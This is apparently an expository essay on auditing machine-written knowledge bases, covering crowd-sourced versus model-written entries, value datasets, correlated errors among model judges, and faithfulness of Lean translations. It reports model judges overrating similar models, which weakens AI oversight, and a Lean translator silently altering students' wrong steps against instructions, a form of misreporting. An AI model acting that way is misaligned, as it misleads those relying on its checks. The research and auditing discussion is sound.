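Before filtering, the machine-written graph was about eight points worse than the human-written one. Discarding the worst fifth of its entries made it better than the human graph, and even the most strictly filtered version was four times as large as the human graph.

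Some of the discarded triples described an event that was nonsense by itself, such as a person who "has a fire in the bath". Others joined two sensible halves that don't fit together, as in "X cannot find his shirt, as a result X is wearing a shirt". The critic seems to detect both kinds. On a measure where a random ranking scores 79.3, a critic given only the event scored 86.2, and one given the whole triple scored 94.0.

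However, the table compares a filtered graph with one that didn't go through the same filter. In a smaller experiment, West and colleagues trained a separate critic for each source, including ATOMIC 2020. Before filtering, raters accepted 84.0% of the human triples and 79.3% of GPT-3's. When each critic kept the best half, the figures were 88.7% and 90.7%, and when each kept 40%, they were equal. Raters accepted clearly more of GPT-3's triples only when the critics kept a fifth or less. Each test set had 300 triples, so the best fifth was only 60. The results suggest that filtering brought GPT-3's entries up to roughly the level of human ones at a far lower cost, and perhaps beyond it when the filtering was very strict.

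People rated at most 13,000 of the graph's 6.46 million triples, or 0.2%, counting both the evaluation and the critic's training data. For the rest, approval means that a model predicted a rater would say yes. The raters agreed with each other only moderately. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Filtering improved the student model. A GPT-2 model trained on the most strictly filtered version produced acceptable inferences 87.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the same kind of model trained on ATOMIC 2020 and 73.3% for GPT-3.

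Later researchers applied the method to other tasks. Acharya, Velasquez and Song (2024), in *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, mention summarising sentences and collecting comparisons between things. They also describe versions in which the student model both writes and rates the output.

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a student model, Kaleido, on statements about values that GPT-4 had written. Kaleido filters its own output by how relevant each statement is to a situation. Raters preferred the largest version's lists to GPT-4's in 58.3% of comparisons, another surprising case of a student beating its teacher. But Kaleido learned relevance from GPT-4's statements, not from human ratings. Its positive examples were statements GPT-4 had written for a situation, and its negative examples were statements from other situations.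 Its relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size, with the share of people who found a statement relevant. An auditor who finds that a critic filtered a knowledge base should therefore ask whose judgments the critic learned to predict.

### Whether anyone can still establish human authorship

ATOMIC 2020 predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so its crowd workers almost certainly wrote their own entries. For later work, the label "written by people" needs more evidence. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The estimate combined a program that detects synthetic text with keystroke records, which show when someone pastes in a finished answer.

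The study was small and used a task that language models do well, and the rate could be much lower for entries that take ten words to write. In a follow-up, Veselovsky and others estimated the rate at around 30% when workers got no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut the rate by about half.

More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants on a survey platform admitted using a language model to answer open-ended questions. People may underreport something they suspect is against the rules. Ratings are even harder to authenticate, because a ticked box contains no prose for a detector to analyse. The political scientist Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that a survey-taking program he built around a language model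 passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

These studies estimate how common model use is in a group, so they can't show who wrote a particular entry. A submission log can't show this either, because it records which account sent the entry. An auditor can put more trust in entries that date from before late 2022 or that people wrote under supervision.

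How much it matters that a crowd worker used a chatbot depends on what the entries are judged against. If she asks it which country Munich is in, the entry is still correct. But if she asks it whether reading a friend's diary is wrong, the researchers get the chatbot's opinion when they were paying for hers.

### Two collections of value statements

The statements behind Kaleido form a dataset called ValuePrism. Sorensen and colleagues started with 1.3 million short texts people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gives moral verdicts. They removed questions by matching keywords, used a language model to filter out texts that didn't describe an action or had nothing to do with morality, and kept 31,000 situations. For each one, GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that people might consider relevant, explained each in a sentence or so, and marked whether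 it supports or opposes the action. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts for it. This produced about 218,000 statements and cost $1,043.80.

Two groups of people then answered different questions about samples of these statements. In the first study, three Mechanical Turk workers decided whether each statement for a tenth of the situations was relevant, sensible and reasonable. The instructions explained "reasonable" as "Even if you disagree with the explanation, could someone else find it reasonable?" All three approved 91% of the statements. The claim that ValuePrism is 91% high quality is based on this result.

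The agreement behind that number is weaker than it looks. Individual workers approved statements 97% of the time, and three people who each said yes at random 97% of the time would all approve about 91% of statements (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.91). Fleiss' kappa was 0.04, which means agreement was close to chance. Sorensen and colleagues correctly point out that kappa tends to be low when nearly all answers are the same. The study shows that few statements struck anyone as unreasonable, but it gives almost no evidence that the workers agreed on which statements were the bad ones.

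In the second study, 613 Americans from varied backgrounds said whether they personally agreed with 683 of the statements. They agreed 81% of the time on average. They reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, though many didn't explain what it was, whereas workers in the first study suggested a missing value, right or duty 0.35% of the time.

Few people agreed with some of the statements. Only 8% agreed that a tenant might have a duty of gratitude to tip the landlord. Other statements divided people by politics. For example, 16 of 17 liberals but only 7 of 17 conservatives agreed with a statement describing a duty to protect life by sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851. Sorensen and colleagues picked these cases because they were extreme, and the groups were very small. Across the whole survey, they found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting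 for the number of tests.

ValuePrism has two possible reference standards. The landlord statement, with 8% agreement, could be good enough if an entry only has to record a consideration that somebody might reasonably hold, but it is wrong if entries are supposed to represent what Americans value.

Delphi was trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes as 1.7 million examples of people's judgments. The Delphi team compiled them semi-automatically from five existing datasets. One of Delphi's verdicts in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) is that mowing the lawn late at night is "rude", but it is "okay" if you live in the middle of nowhere.

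In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) examined where those datasets came from. Three of the five draw largely or entirely on "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Crowd workers added judgments, such as choosing the less ethical of two actions for one dataset and writing general rules of thumb for another. Where the datasets reported who these workers were, the workers were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States.

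A single agreement figure for the Norm Bank would mean little, because different people answered different questions for its five datasets. One of them, Social-Chem-101, includes workers' estimates of what share of people would probably agree with a judgment. These estimates don't measure agreement, because each is one worker's guess about other people's opinions and those people were not surveyed.

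The four roles now look like this:

| Role | ATOMIC 2020 | ATOMIC10x | Norm Bank | ValuePrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Reddit users and crowd workers | GPT-4, for situations that people typed in |
| Design | Researchers | Researchers, with ATOMIC's relations | Five dataset teams, then the Delphi team | Researchers |
| Rating | Crowd workers, on a sample | Crowd workers, on up to 0.2%; the critic on the rest | Crowd workers, in different ways for each dataset | Crowd workers, on about 10% |
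| Responsibility | The research team | The research team | Disputed | The research team |

Talat and colleagues question who is responsible for Delphi's verdicts. A crowd worker can defend or withdraw her own judgment, but Delphi recombines thousands of such judgments into verdicts on situations the workers never saw. The workers didn't agree to those verdicts and may not know about them. The Delphi team presented the model as a description of what people think. So if a verdict unfairly condemns someone, it isn't clear who should answer for it.

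Human rating also makes a machine-written base expensive. Sorensen and colleagues spent 4,680 dollars on having workers check a tenth of ValuePrism, or about 21 cents per statement, compared with half a cent for GPT-4 to write one. Checking all 218,000 statements the same way would cost around 47,000 dollars and would still show only whether they seemed reasonable to the workers.

### Whether people have to write their own values

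A reader can check (Munich, locatedIn, Germany) without knowing who wrote it. But the correctness of the invented entry about reading a friend's diary depends partly on whether the people it represents endorse it. Authorship therefore arguably matters more for values than for facts. Writing a statement forces a person to work out what she thinks, whereas someone who reads a finished statement may agree with a view she would never have reached herself. Whoever writes the statements also decides which considerations come up.

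Talat and colleagues add a political reason in their criticism of Delphi. They argue that a society's ethics forms through debate and dissent, so it can't be found by averaging existing opinions. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be very accurate because there is a true weight to estimate. Moral questions have no such independent measurement, and majorities have supported slavery and discrimination. If a machine writes down the prevailing view and people merely confirm it, the dissenters who might have changed that view never get to speak.

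The reply is that approval is enough if people know what they are approving. Few people draft their own wills or the constitutions they vote on, but we still treat a will as expressing its signer's wishes if she understood it and was free to refuse. By the same reasoning, the diary entry is correct if the people concerned understand it and agree with it, whether GPT-4 or a neighbour wrote it.

The reply seems right about what makes an entry correct. Suppose GPT-4 composes the diary entry and everyone in a village reads it, understands it and agrees. The entry would then be a correct statement of the village's values, even though a model wrote it. People wrote the judgments in the Norm Bank, but a Reddit user's verdict on a stranger's quarrel doesn't commit anyone else to it. So human authorship is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct value statement.

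But the reply depends on informed approval, and ValuePrism has very little of it. The 91% figure doesn't show this approval, because those workers judged whether somebody else could find a statement reasonable. The second study asked for personal agreement, but it covered 0.3% of the statements and included only people in the United States. Its participants also read GPT-4's list before considering what was missing, which may have narrowed what they thought of.

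The design limited their answers too. One participant wrote "Take care of orphan is not wrong", which judges an action and doesn't fit the categories of value, right and duty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that some perspectives don't fit their framework. People can approve or reject every entry and still have no say over the categories, so informed approval should cover the schema too.

The worry that a composer will leave things out is harder to dismiss, but human composers may be no better in this respect. Sorensen and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4 listed a wider range of considerations than they did, but that their own lists were more accurate. To test this, some members of a community could write considerations for 100 situations under supervision, and GPT-4 could write its own. Other members would then judge the mixed list without knowing who wrote each statement, and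 could edit any of them. If the human list contained popular points that GPT-4 had missed, asking members to approve GPT-4's list alone would not have revealed those omissions.

A critic could reduce the work of getting approval by predicting which statements people would endorse. An accurate prediction is good evidence when the knowledge base only describes a community's values, but when the base will govern how a system treats people, predicting their consent is a poor substitute for asking them.

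Another option is to compare a knowledge base with a text that already has some public standing. Sorensen and colleagues extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found matches in ValuePrism for all but one, the protection of privacy. Their search may have missed a match, since one of their published examples includes a right to privacy. The comparison shows that ValuePrism contains the Declaration's rights, but not whether anyone endorses the thousands of other rights that GPT-4 wrote.

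## Deciding what counts as an independent reason to accept an entry

If everyone in a village endorses a statement of the village's values, their endorsement helps make it correct. Endorsement can't do this for facts about the world. The entry (Munich, locatedIn, Austria) would be false even if a million people approved it, because Munich is in Germany. An entry like this needs a justification that is independent of people's approval.

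### Why a log of how an entry was made is not evidence for it

GPTKB 2.0 keeps detailed records of how its entries came about. Its website shows the prompt and candidates behind each merge, where a name came from, and the paths the crawl took from Vannevar Bush to a fact. For example, "The Big Apple", now an alias of New York City, came from the triple (Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple). In their paper on the website, Hu and colleagues call this kind of provenance "itself evidence of trustworthiness", but in their paper on how they built the base, they write that it "does not provide evidence for why a fact should be trusted".

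The paper on construction is closer to the truth for anyone who wants to know about the world. Evidence for a claim must be more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. A derivation record, a log of how the software produced an entry, mostly fails this test. If GPT-5.1 had falsely stated that the Emerald City is in Nebraska, the log would contain the same prompt, a similar list of candidates and an equally clean path from Vannevar Bush.

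The log records GPT-5.1's statements and also helps readers check merges. A reader who knows that "the Big Apple" means New York can see that GPT-5-mini matched the name correctly. But that confirmation comes from her own prior knowledge, and the log only shows her where to apply it.

A reference to a source would help more, but GPT-5.1 has no record of its sources. During training, a model predicts each next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. If a company history places BMW's beginnings in Munich, that sentence changes many weights a little, and millions of other passages change the same weights. Afterwards, the model is more likely to write "Munich", but the weights don't record that the company history or any other passage contributed to this. They also don't reliably reflect the difference between thirty independent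 reports and one report that twenty-nine websites copied, although a historian would treat these very differently.

Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes training as compression that keeps the statistical structure of text but loses the relations between claims and their evidence. Citations have a statistical structure too, so a model can write a plausible author, title and year that don't lead to any supporting document. If Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to add references to its own triples, they would have to check those references too.

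Kelly considers this a structural feature that better documentation or audit trails couldn't fix. That seems right about the weights but too strong about systems built around them. For example, the items in Co-LMLM's external store link to their source documents. Someone with access to the training data could also search it for passages that support a triple. A supporting passage is evidence whether or not the model read it, though the search might not show which passage the model learned from.

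### Which checks share the model's mistakes

A check is independent of a model to the extent that it doesn't repeat the model's mistakes. Here are the usual checks, from least to most independent:

| Check | Mistakes it tends to share with the model | Mistakes it is good at catching |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same model again | Anything the model has learned wrongly | Answers that vary by chance |
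| Asking a second model | Mistakes common in both models' training text | Quirks of one model |
| A critic trained on human ratings | Popular misconceptions | Nonsense and odd combinations |
| A model judge with web search | Mistakes on web pages | Inventions that no page supports |
| A person reading a cited source | Mistakes in that source, if the model learned them too | Inventions and misreadings |
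| A measurement | Few | Mistakes in the written sources |
| A formal proof | Mistakes in translating the claim | Mistakes in reasoning |

Asking the same model again catches only unstable answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls the errors this misses "self-consistent", meaning that the model's default answer is wrong and 15 more answers, sampled with some randomness, all mean the same thing. If GPT-4.1 named McKinley sixteen times, that would be good evidence that it firmly holds the false belief. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a similar mistake in 2000. A driver looks at her fuel gauge, believes what it shows, counts the reading as correct, and after many such readings concludes that the gauge is reliable.

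A critic model learns from people, so its mistakes have a different origin, but they can still overlap with the generator's. For example, if most raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the critic will probably learn to accept this too, and a generator trained on the same people's writing may well have produced it.

A person who reads a cited source has to check that it exists, supports the claim, and is about the right entity, and should also ask how its author could have known. A measurement avoids this last question, but the entry still needs a definite meaning. For example, someone could check (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km) with a ruler and a map. The straight-line distance is a little over 60 kilometres, so the entry can be right only if it means the distance by road.

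An independent source isn't necessarily accurate. A crowd worker who has never heard of Calusa Beach shares none of GPT-5.1's mistakes about it, but her guess is worthless. An auditor has to consider both independence and accuracy, and researchers have measured both for second models.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used answers recorded by two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

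On HELM, where each question has three wrong answers, two models that both missed a question gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the average was 42% and chance was 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

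Simple agreement is a poor measure of how alike two models are, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that independent models with the same accuracies would reach:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
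```

For example, two models might each be right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and would share a wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they agree on 88% of questions, their similarity is 0.36. A similarity of 0 would mean that they agree only as often as independent models. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

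Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group that came from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity affects how models judge each other. Nine models judged the answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

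These were models of 2024 and earlier. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model picked the better of two responses in 400 cases with known labels. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. They erred on the same case 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models was much lower, at 0.07.

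Part of the high figure may come from wrong labels. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same error, and such cases become a larger share of the apparent errors as judges improve. When Hossain and colleagues flipped 1% to 10% of the labels at random, the average correlation hardly changed, but they used ten small judges that were right only about 63% of the time. For better judges, the effect can be large. If 3% of the labels are wrong and two fully independent judges are actually right 95% of the time, they will appear to be right about 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.33. So the true correlation between the three frontier models could be well below 0.56, though probably not zero.

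Adding independent voters doesn't always help either. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small ones, the errors became much less correlated, but the majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

How much models' errors overlap also depends on the kind of question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The findings in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) are more favorable to panels that combine models from different families. The whole panel shared almost no errors in mathematics, but it always shared some in science.

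This difference makes sense, because a wrong calculation can end in any number, while a legal question often has one tempting wrong answer. The same should apply to a knowledge base. A GPT model and a Llama model gave different wrong birth dates for Ilya Sutskever, so comparing them would have exposed the problem. Two models are more likely to share a mistake that many people make, such as one about a country's capital or the inventor of a famous device, so a second model's agreement is weaker evidence for such entries.

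### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a model has written 1,000 entries, of which 100 are false, and an auditor asks a second model to approve or reject each one. The second model is also wrong about 100 of the 1,000. The auditor keeps the entries that it approves. How many of those are false depends on how often the two models are wrong about the same entry:

```
share of entries both get wrong = p² + r · p · (1 − p)
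```

Here p is each model's error rate, 0.1, and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, both models are wrong on 0.01 of the entries, or 10 out of 1,000. If r is 0.56, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 60 out of 1,000.

| Correlation | False entries approved | True entries approved | False share of approved entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 828 | 3.3% |
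| 0.56 | 60 | 860 | 6.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |

A second model whose errors were independent of the first's would reduce the share of false entries from 10% to 1.2%. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.56, the share falls only to 6.6%, even though the second model is still 90% accurate. An auditor who knew only that accuracy would underestimate the share of false entries among those approved by a factor of about five.

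Asking more models runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures a panel's worth with a formula from survey statistics, where k is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation:

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)
```

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation r can never raise this number above 1/r, which is about 2.6 votes here and 1.8 at a correlation of 0.56.

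When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous enough to divide the annotators, so a few of the models' errors may be reasonable readings that most annotators rejected. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the models and independent judges.

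A panel can still save work if someone measures its errors first. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples for this. For a knowledge base, an auditor could check a few hundred entries against good sources, have the panel judge the same entries, and count how many of the false ones it approves. That count includes the effect of correlated errors, so the auditor doesn't have to assume anything about them. The result applies only to entries of the same kind, because a panel that catches invented villages may still approve outdated entries about congressmen.

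### When the web repeats the model

In the evaluation of GPTKB 2.0, a triple counted as "true" if web sources directly supported it. This is a much better check than asking another model, because the judge can read text that wasn't generated for the evaluation. But GPT-5.1 learned mostly from the same kind of text, so the web sources are only partly independent of it.

Web search is a strong test for entries the model invented but a weak one for errors it learned from the web. If GPT-5.1 invents a beach, a search will probably find no page about it, and the entry fails. If GPT-5.1 learned a wrong birth date from a popular website, the search may return the same website, and the entry passes. The agreement then shows only that the model copied the page correctly.

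Model-written text creates a more direct kind of circularity. GPTKB 2.0 is on the web, with a page for each entity. An agent that searches for an obscure subject could find its GPTKB page, or an article whose author relied on a chatbot, and take either as confirmation. Such pages make little difference for Munich, because thousands of older pages exist. But more than half of GPTKB 2.0's entities occur only once, and for some of them a search might return only a single model-written page.

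An auditor can at least block the knowledge base's own site from the search results. For older facts, she can use archived pages from before late 2022, when few people had access to a capable chatbot. These pages don't cover recent events, and they can contain human errors that models later learned.

It is better to trace each claim back to someone who was in a position to know. The clerk of the House of Representatives keeps the official list of its members, so that list is better evidence of who represents Ohio's 7th district than fifty websites that may have copied from each other. A person who reads a cited page needs to trace its claims too, because the page may repeat an error copied from somewhere else. The clerk's list may also be in GPT-5.1's training data, but it is still independent of the model, because the clerk didn't get the names from GPT-5.1.

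### What a formal proof leaves unchecked

Mathematics is the one area where a derivation record can also be evidence. A proof lists the steps from the assumptions to the conclusion, and if every step is valid, the conclusion follows. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks each step mechanically, using the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

But Lean checks a formal statement, and somebody or something has to translate the original claim into that statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates what can go wrong with a theorem from calculus: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is bounded and includes its boundary points, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1.) Here are three possible translations, in words:

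- A: If K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K, then some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- B: The same, but without "not empty".
- C: The same as A, except that it ends "then for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x)".

Version A is faithful, but Version B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no x. Anyone who tried to prove B would fail and might then notice the missing condition.

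Version C is more dangerous because it is true but almost trivial. For any y, we can choose x = y, and f(y) ≤ f(y) always holds. The proof takes one line and doesn't use the continuity of f. Lean would accept it, and a careless reader could conclude that Lean had verified the theorem about maxima.

Models make such mistakes often. Besides *The Faithfulness Gap*, *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), *Beyond Compilation* (2026) and *LeanSide* (2026) have measured how often, each on different material:

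| Work | Material that a model translated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* | Competition problems | People judged 62.7% of the translations correct; an automated judge reported 97.5% |
| *The Faithfulness Gap* | Graduate-level analysis | 19% changed the meaning, in a pilot study |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 227 university-level statements | 87.2% compiled, but a judge accepted only 57.7% as faithful |
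| *LeanSide* | Steps in students' proofs | Experts found 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully handled |

A statement compiles if Lean accepts it as well-formed, much as a triple parses. In *Beyond Compilation*, human reviewers checked every compiling translation the judge had rejected. They confirmed errors in 23.8% of the 227 statements, which is more than a quarter of those that compiled. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. The share of rejections that are mistaken rises as translators improve. For two of the models, only 4 of 54 rejections were real translation errors.

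The *LeanSide* result matters most for checking claims that might be false. The software handled incorrect steps unfaithfully about ten times as often as correct ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices with incompatible sizes. The faithful translation wouldn't compile, so the software kept revising it until it did, silently correcting the student's mistake. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when that meaning was wrong.

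The same thing could happen to a knowledge base of mathematical facts. Suppose a base contains a slightly false theorem, and a model corrects the error while translating the theorem into Lean. If Lean verified the corrected version and the software marked the original as proved, the false entry would have the highest verification status in the base.

So readers still have to check the meaning. For the benchmark in *MathAdv* (2026), a second language model and a human expert compare each Lean statement with the original, and another expert reviews it before approval. This is still much less work than checking a long proof by hand, because the reader only has to understand the statement, which may be three lines long when the proof is three hundred. Engineers who verify software face the same problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the team behind seL4, an operating-system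 core with a formal proof of correctness, needed many rounds of revision to make the specification match what the system was supposed to do.

Few entries in a general knowledge base are mathematical, and logic alone cannot prove that BMW started in Munich. A proof from other triples establishes its conclusion only if those triples are true. For example, a program could use the McKinley triple in a valid proof that McKinley is alive.

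### Whether a good track record is enough

Someone might object that these requirements are too strict. People rely on their eyesight without knowing any optics, and a traveller trusts a railway timetable without knowing who compiled it. Reliabilism, a view the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended in 1979, generalises from such cases. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. On this view, if nineteen out of twenty of GPT-5.1's triples are true, a user could be justified in accepting the next one even if it has no reference.

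Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, would reject this. They argue that a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, which fits the statistics of text and has no step that aims at truth. In their view, the output is true only when those statistics happen to match the facts. They add that connecting a model to documents or databases makes its answers look more reliable without giving the model what normally makes reliability possible.

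Quattrociocchi and colleagues' description of the process may be too simple. Kelly reviews experiments in which researchers found a pattern of activity inside a model that separates true statements from false ones across several subjects, and changed how truthful the model's output was by altering that pattern. More importantly, a reliabilist doesn't need the process to aim at truth. People are right to trust a good thermometer even though it doesn't aim at anything. The argument of Quattrociocchi and colleagues does imply that a model's accuracy in one area is weak evidence of its accuracy in another, because the statistics of text may match the facts about capital cities but not those about minor officials.

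The reliabilist reply therefore depends on using the record for the right kind of entry. Any belief comes from many processes at once, some broad and some narrow, and philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the generality problem. Human judges confirmed 96% of a sample of GPTKB 2.0's entities, but only 90.5% of those missing from Wikidata. The record can be far worse for a narrow category. For the missing *spouse* triples, GPT-4.1 named the right person only 9% of the time. A user who wants to know about an obscure person's marriage should go by that figure, not the average for the whole base.

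The track record also has to come from a check that doesn't share the model's errors. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to grade other models and found that it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones. A company that tested its knowledge base this way could report an excellent track record that partly reflected shared mistakes. Reliabilism therefore still requires independent checks, but it allows an auditor to make them on a sample instead of on all 38.4 million triples.

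A record that is good enough for one triple may not be good enough for a conclusion that needs several. If each triple has a 95% chance of being true and the errors are independent, there is about a 60% chance that all ten triples behind a conclusion are true. The emergency planner has this problem because one wrong distance can make the list of towns wrong.

Finally, the record applies to entries picked at random, and people rarely use a knowledge base that way. Suppose 98% of a base's entries about office-holders are true, and a journalist searches it for members of Congress who were born before 1850 and are still serving. No true entry can match, so every result, including the entry for McKinley, will be false.

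## Estimating how many entries are right

Nobody can check 38.4 million triples by hand, so any figure for the accuracy of a large knowledge base comes from a sample. The usual measure is precision, which *Machine Knowledge* (2020) defines as the number of correct statements in the base divided by the total number of statements in it. An auditor can get a usable estimate of precision from a few hundred entries if she chooses and judges them carefully.

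### How to run an audit

1. Fix the reference standard. To find out whether triples are true of the world, judges compare them with outside sources. To find out whether they match GPT-5.1's beliefs, judges have to question GPT-5.1.
2. Draw the sample by stratum, meaning a group of entries such as one relation or one subject area. *KGEval* (2016) recommends measuring accuracy for each relation because this shows where a base is weak. For an overall figure, weight each stratum by its share of the base. Judges work faster if they check several triples about one subject, as *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) explains, but such triples also tend to be right or wrong together, so they tell the auditor less.
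3. Define the labels before judging starts. In particular, decide what to do with a triple that no source supports or contradicts.
4. Choose judges who are unlikely to share the model's mistakes. If a model does the judging, have people label some of the same entries.
5. Have two people judge the same entries separately, and measure how far they agree beyond chance.
6. Report the sample size and an interval along with the percentage.

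*Knowledge-Based Version Incompatibility Detection for Deep Learning* (2023) reports a small audit that follows several of these steps. The knowledge base held 3,124 statements about which versions of software components work together, and the researchers drew 343 at random. Two of them independently checked each statement online, with high agreement (kappa 0.89), and then settled their disagreements. They found 287 statements correct, or 83.7%. Of the errors, 64% came from attaching a version number to the wrong component, 27% from the language model that read the source posts, and 9% from mistakes in the posts themselves.

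### The audit of GPTKB v1.5

Ghosh and colleagues sampled GPTKB v1.5 by exploration layer. The first layer is the seed entity, and each later layer consists of entities found in the previous layer's triples. They drew 100 triples and 100 entities from each layer after the first. For each triple, a program searched the web for the subject and the object and gave the top five snippets to Llama 3.1 70B, which judged 75% of the triples true and 5.5% plausible, leaving 19.5% false. Accuracy stayed about the same from layer to layer, although entities in deeper layers were less often in Wikidata.

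The results varied somewhat by domain:

| Subject area | Judged false | Judged true | Judged plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 27.3% | 72.7% | 0% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 67.5% | 8.4% |
| Science | 23.8% | 70.6% | 5.6% |
| Business | 23.0% | 68.9% | 8.1% |
| Organizations | 20.0% | 72.2% | 7.8% |
| People | 19.3% | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Places | 17.5% | 75.7% | 6.8% |

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that politics has no "plausible" triples because the model mirrors the polarised way people talk about politics, but a small sample is a simpler explanation. They don't give the number of triples per domain, but 8 true and 3 false triples would produce exactly these percentages. If there were only 11 triples, the false rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 57%, and the lack of plausible triples could be due to chance.

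To see what kinds of errors occur, the team also checked random triples by hand until they had 50 that they couldn't verify. In 32 of these, the object was wrong but often related to the right answer. For example, McKinley did represent Ohio in Congress, but in other districts and more than a century ago. Nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or non-existent, such as "John Stewart (British Army officer, died 1811)". The remaining nine had dubious relations, like the *hasMethod* triple. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many triples they checked to find these 50, so this check doesn't provide a human estimate of the error rate to compare with Llama's.

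### Why GPT-4.1 does better on a benchmark

OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 scores 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model is less factually accurate than such benchmarks suggest. Their warning is reasonable, but much of the gap between 90.2% and 75% could come from how the two figures are produced.

MMLU shows the model four options, so it only has to recognise the right one, and guessing alone would score 25%. People also chose the questions in advance. During elicitation, GPT-4.1 has to supply the answer itself, on subjects that an exam would be unlikely to cover, such as small Bavarian villages. The clustering step also introduced errors into GPTKB v1.5 by replacing some of GPT-4.1's relations.

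The judge's errors may explain much of the rest. The search query left out the relation, so the five snippets might not address the claim, and a judge that finds no support can easily call a true triple false. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) warns that search-based checking underestimates precision for this reason.

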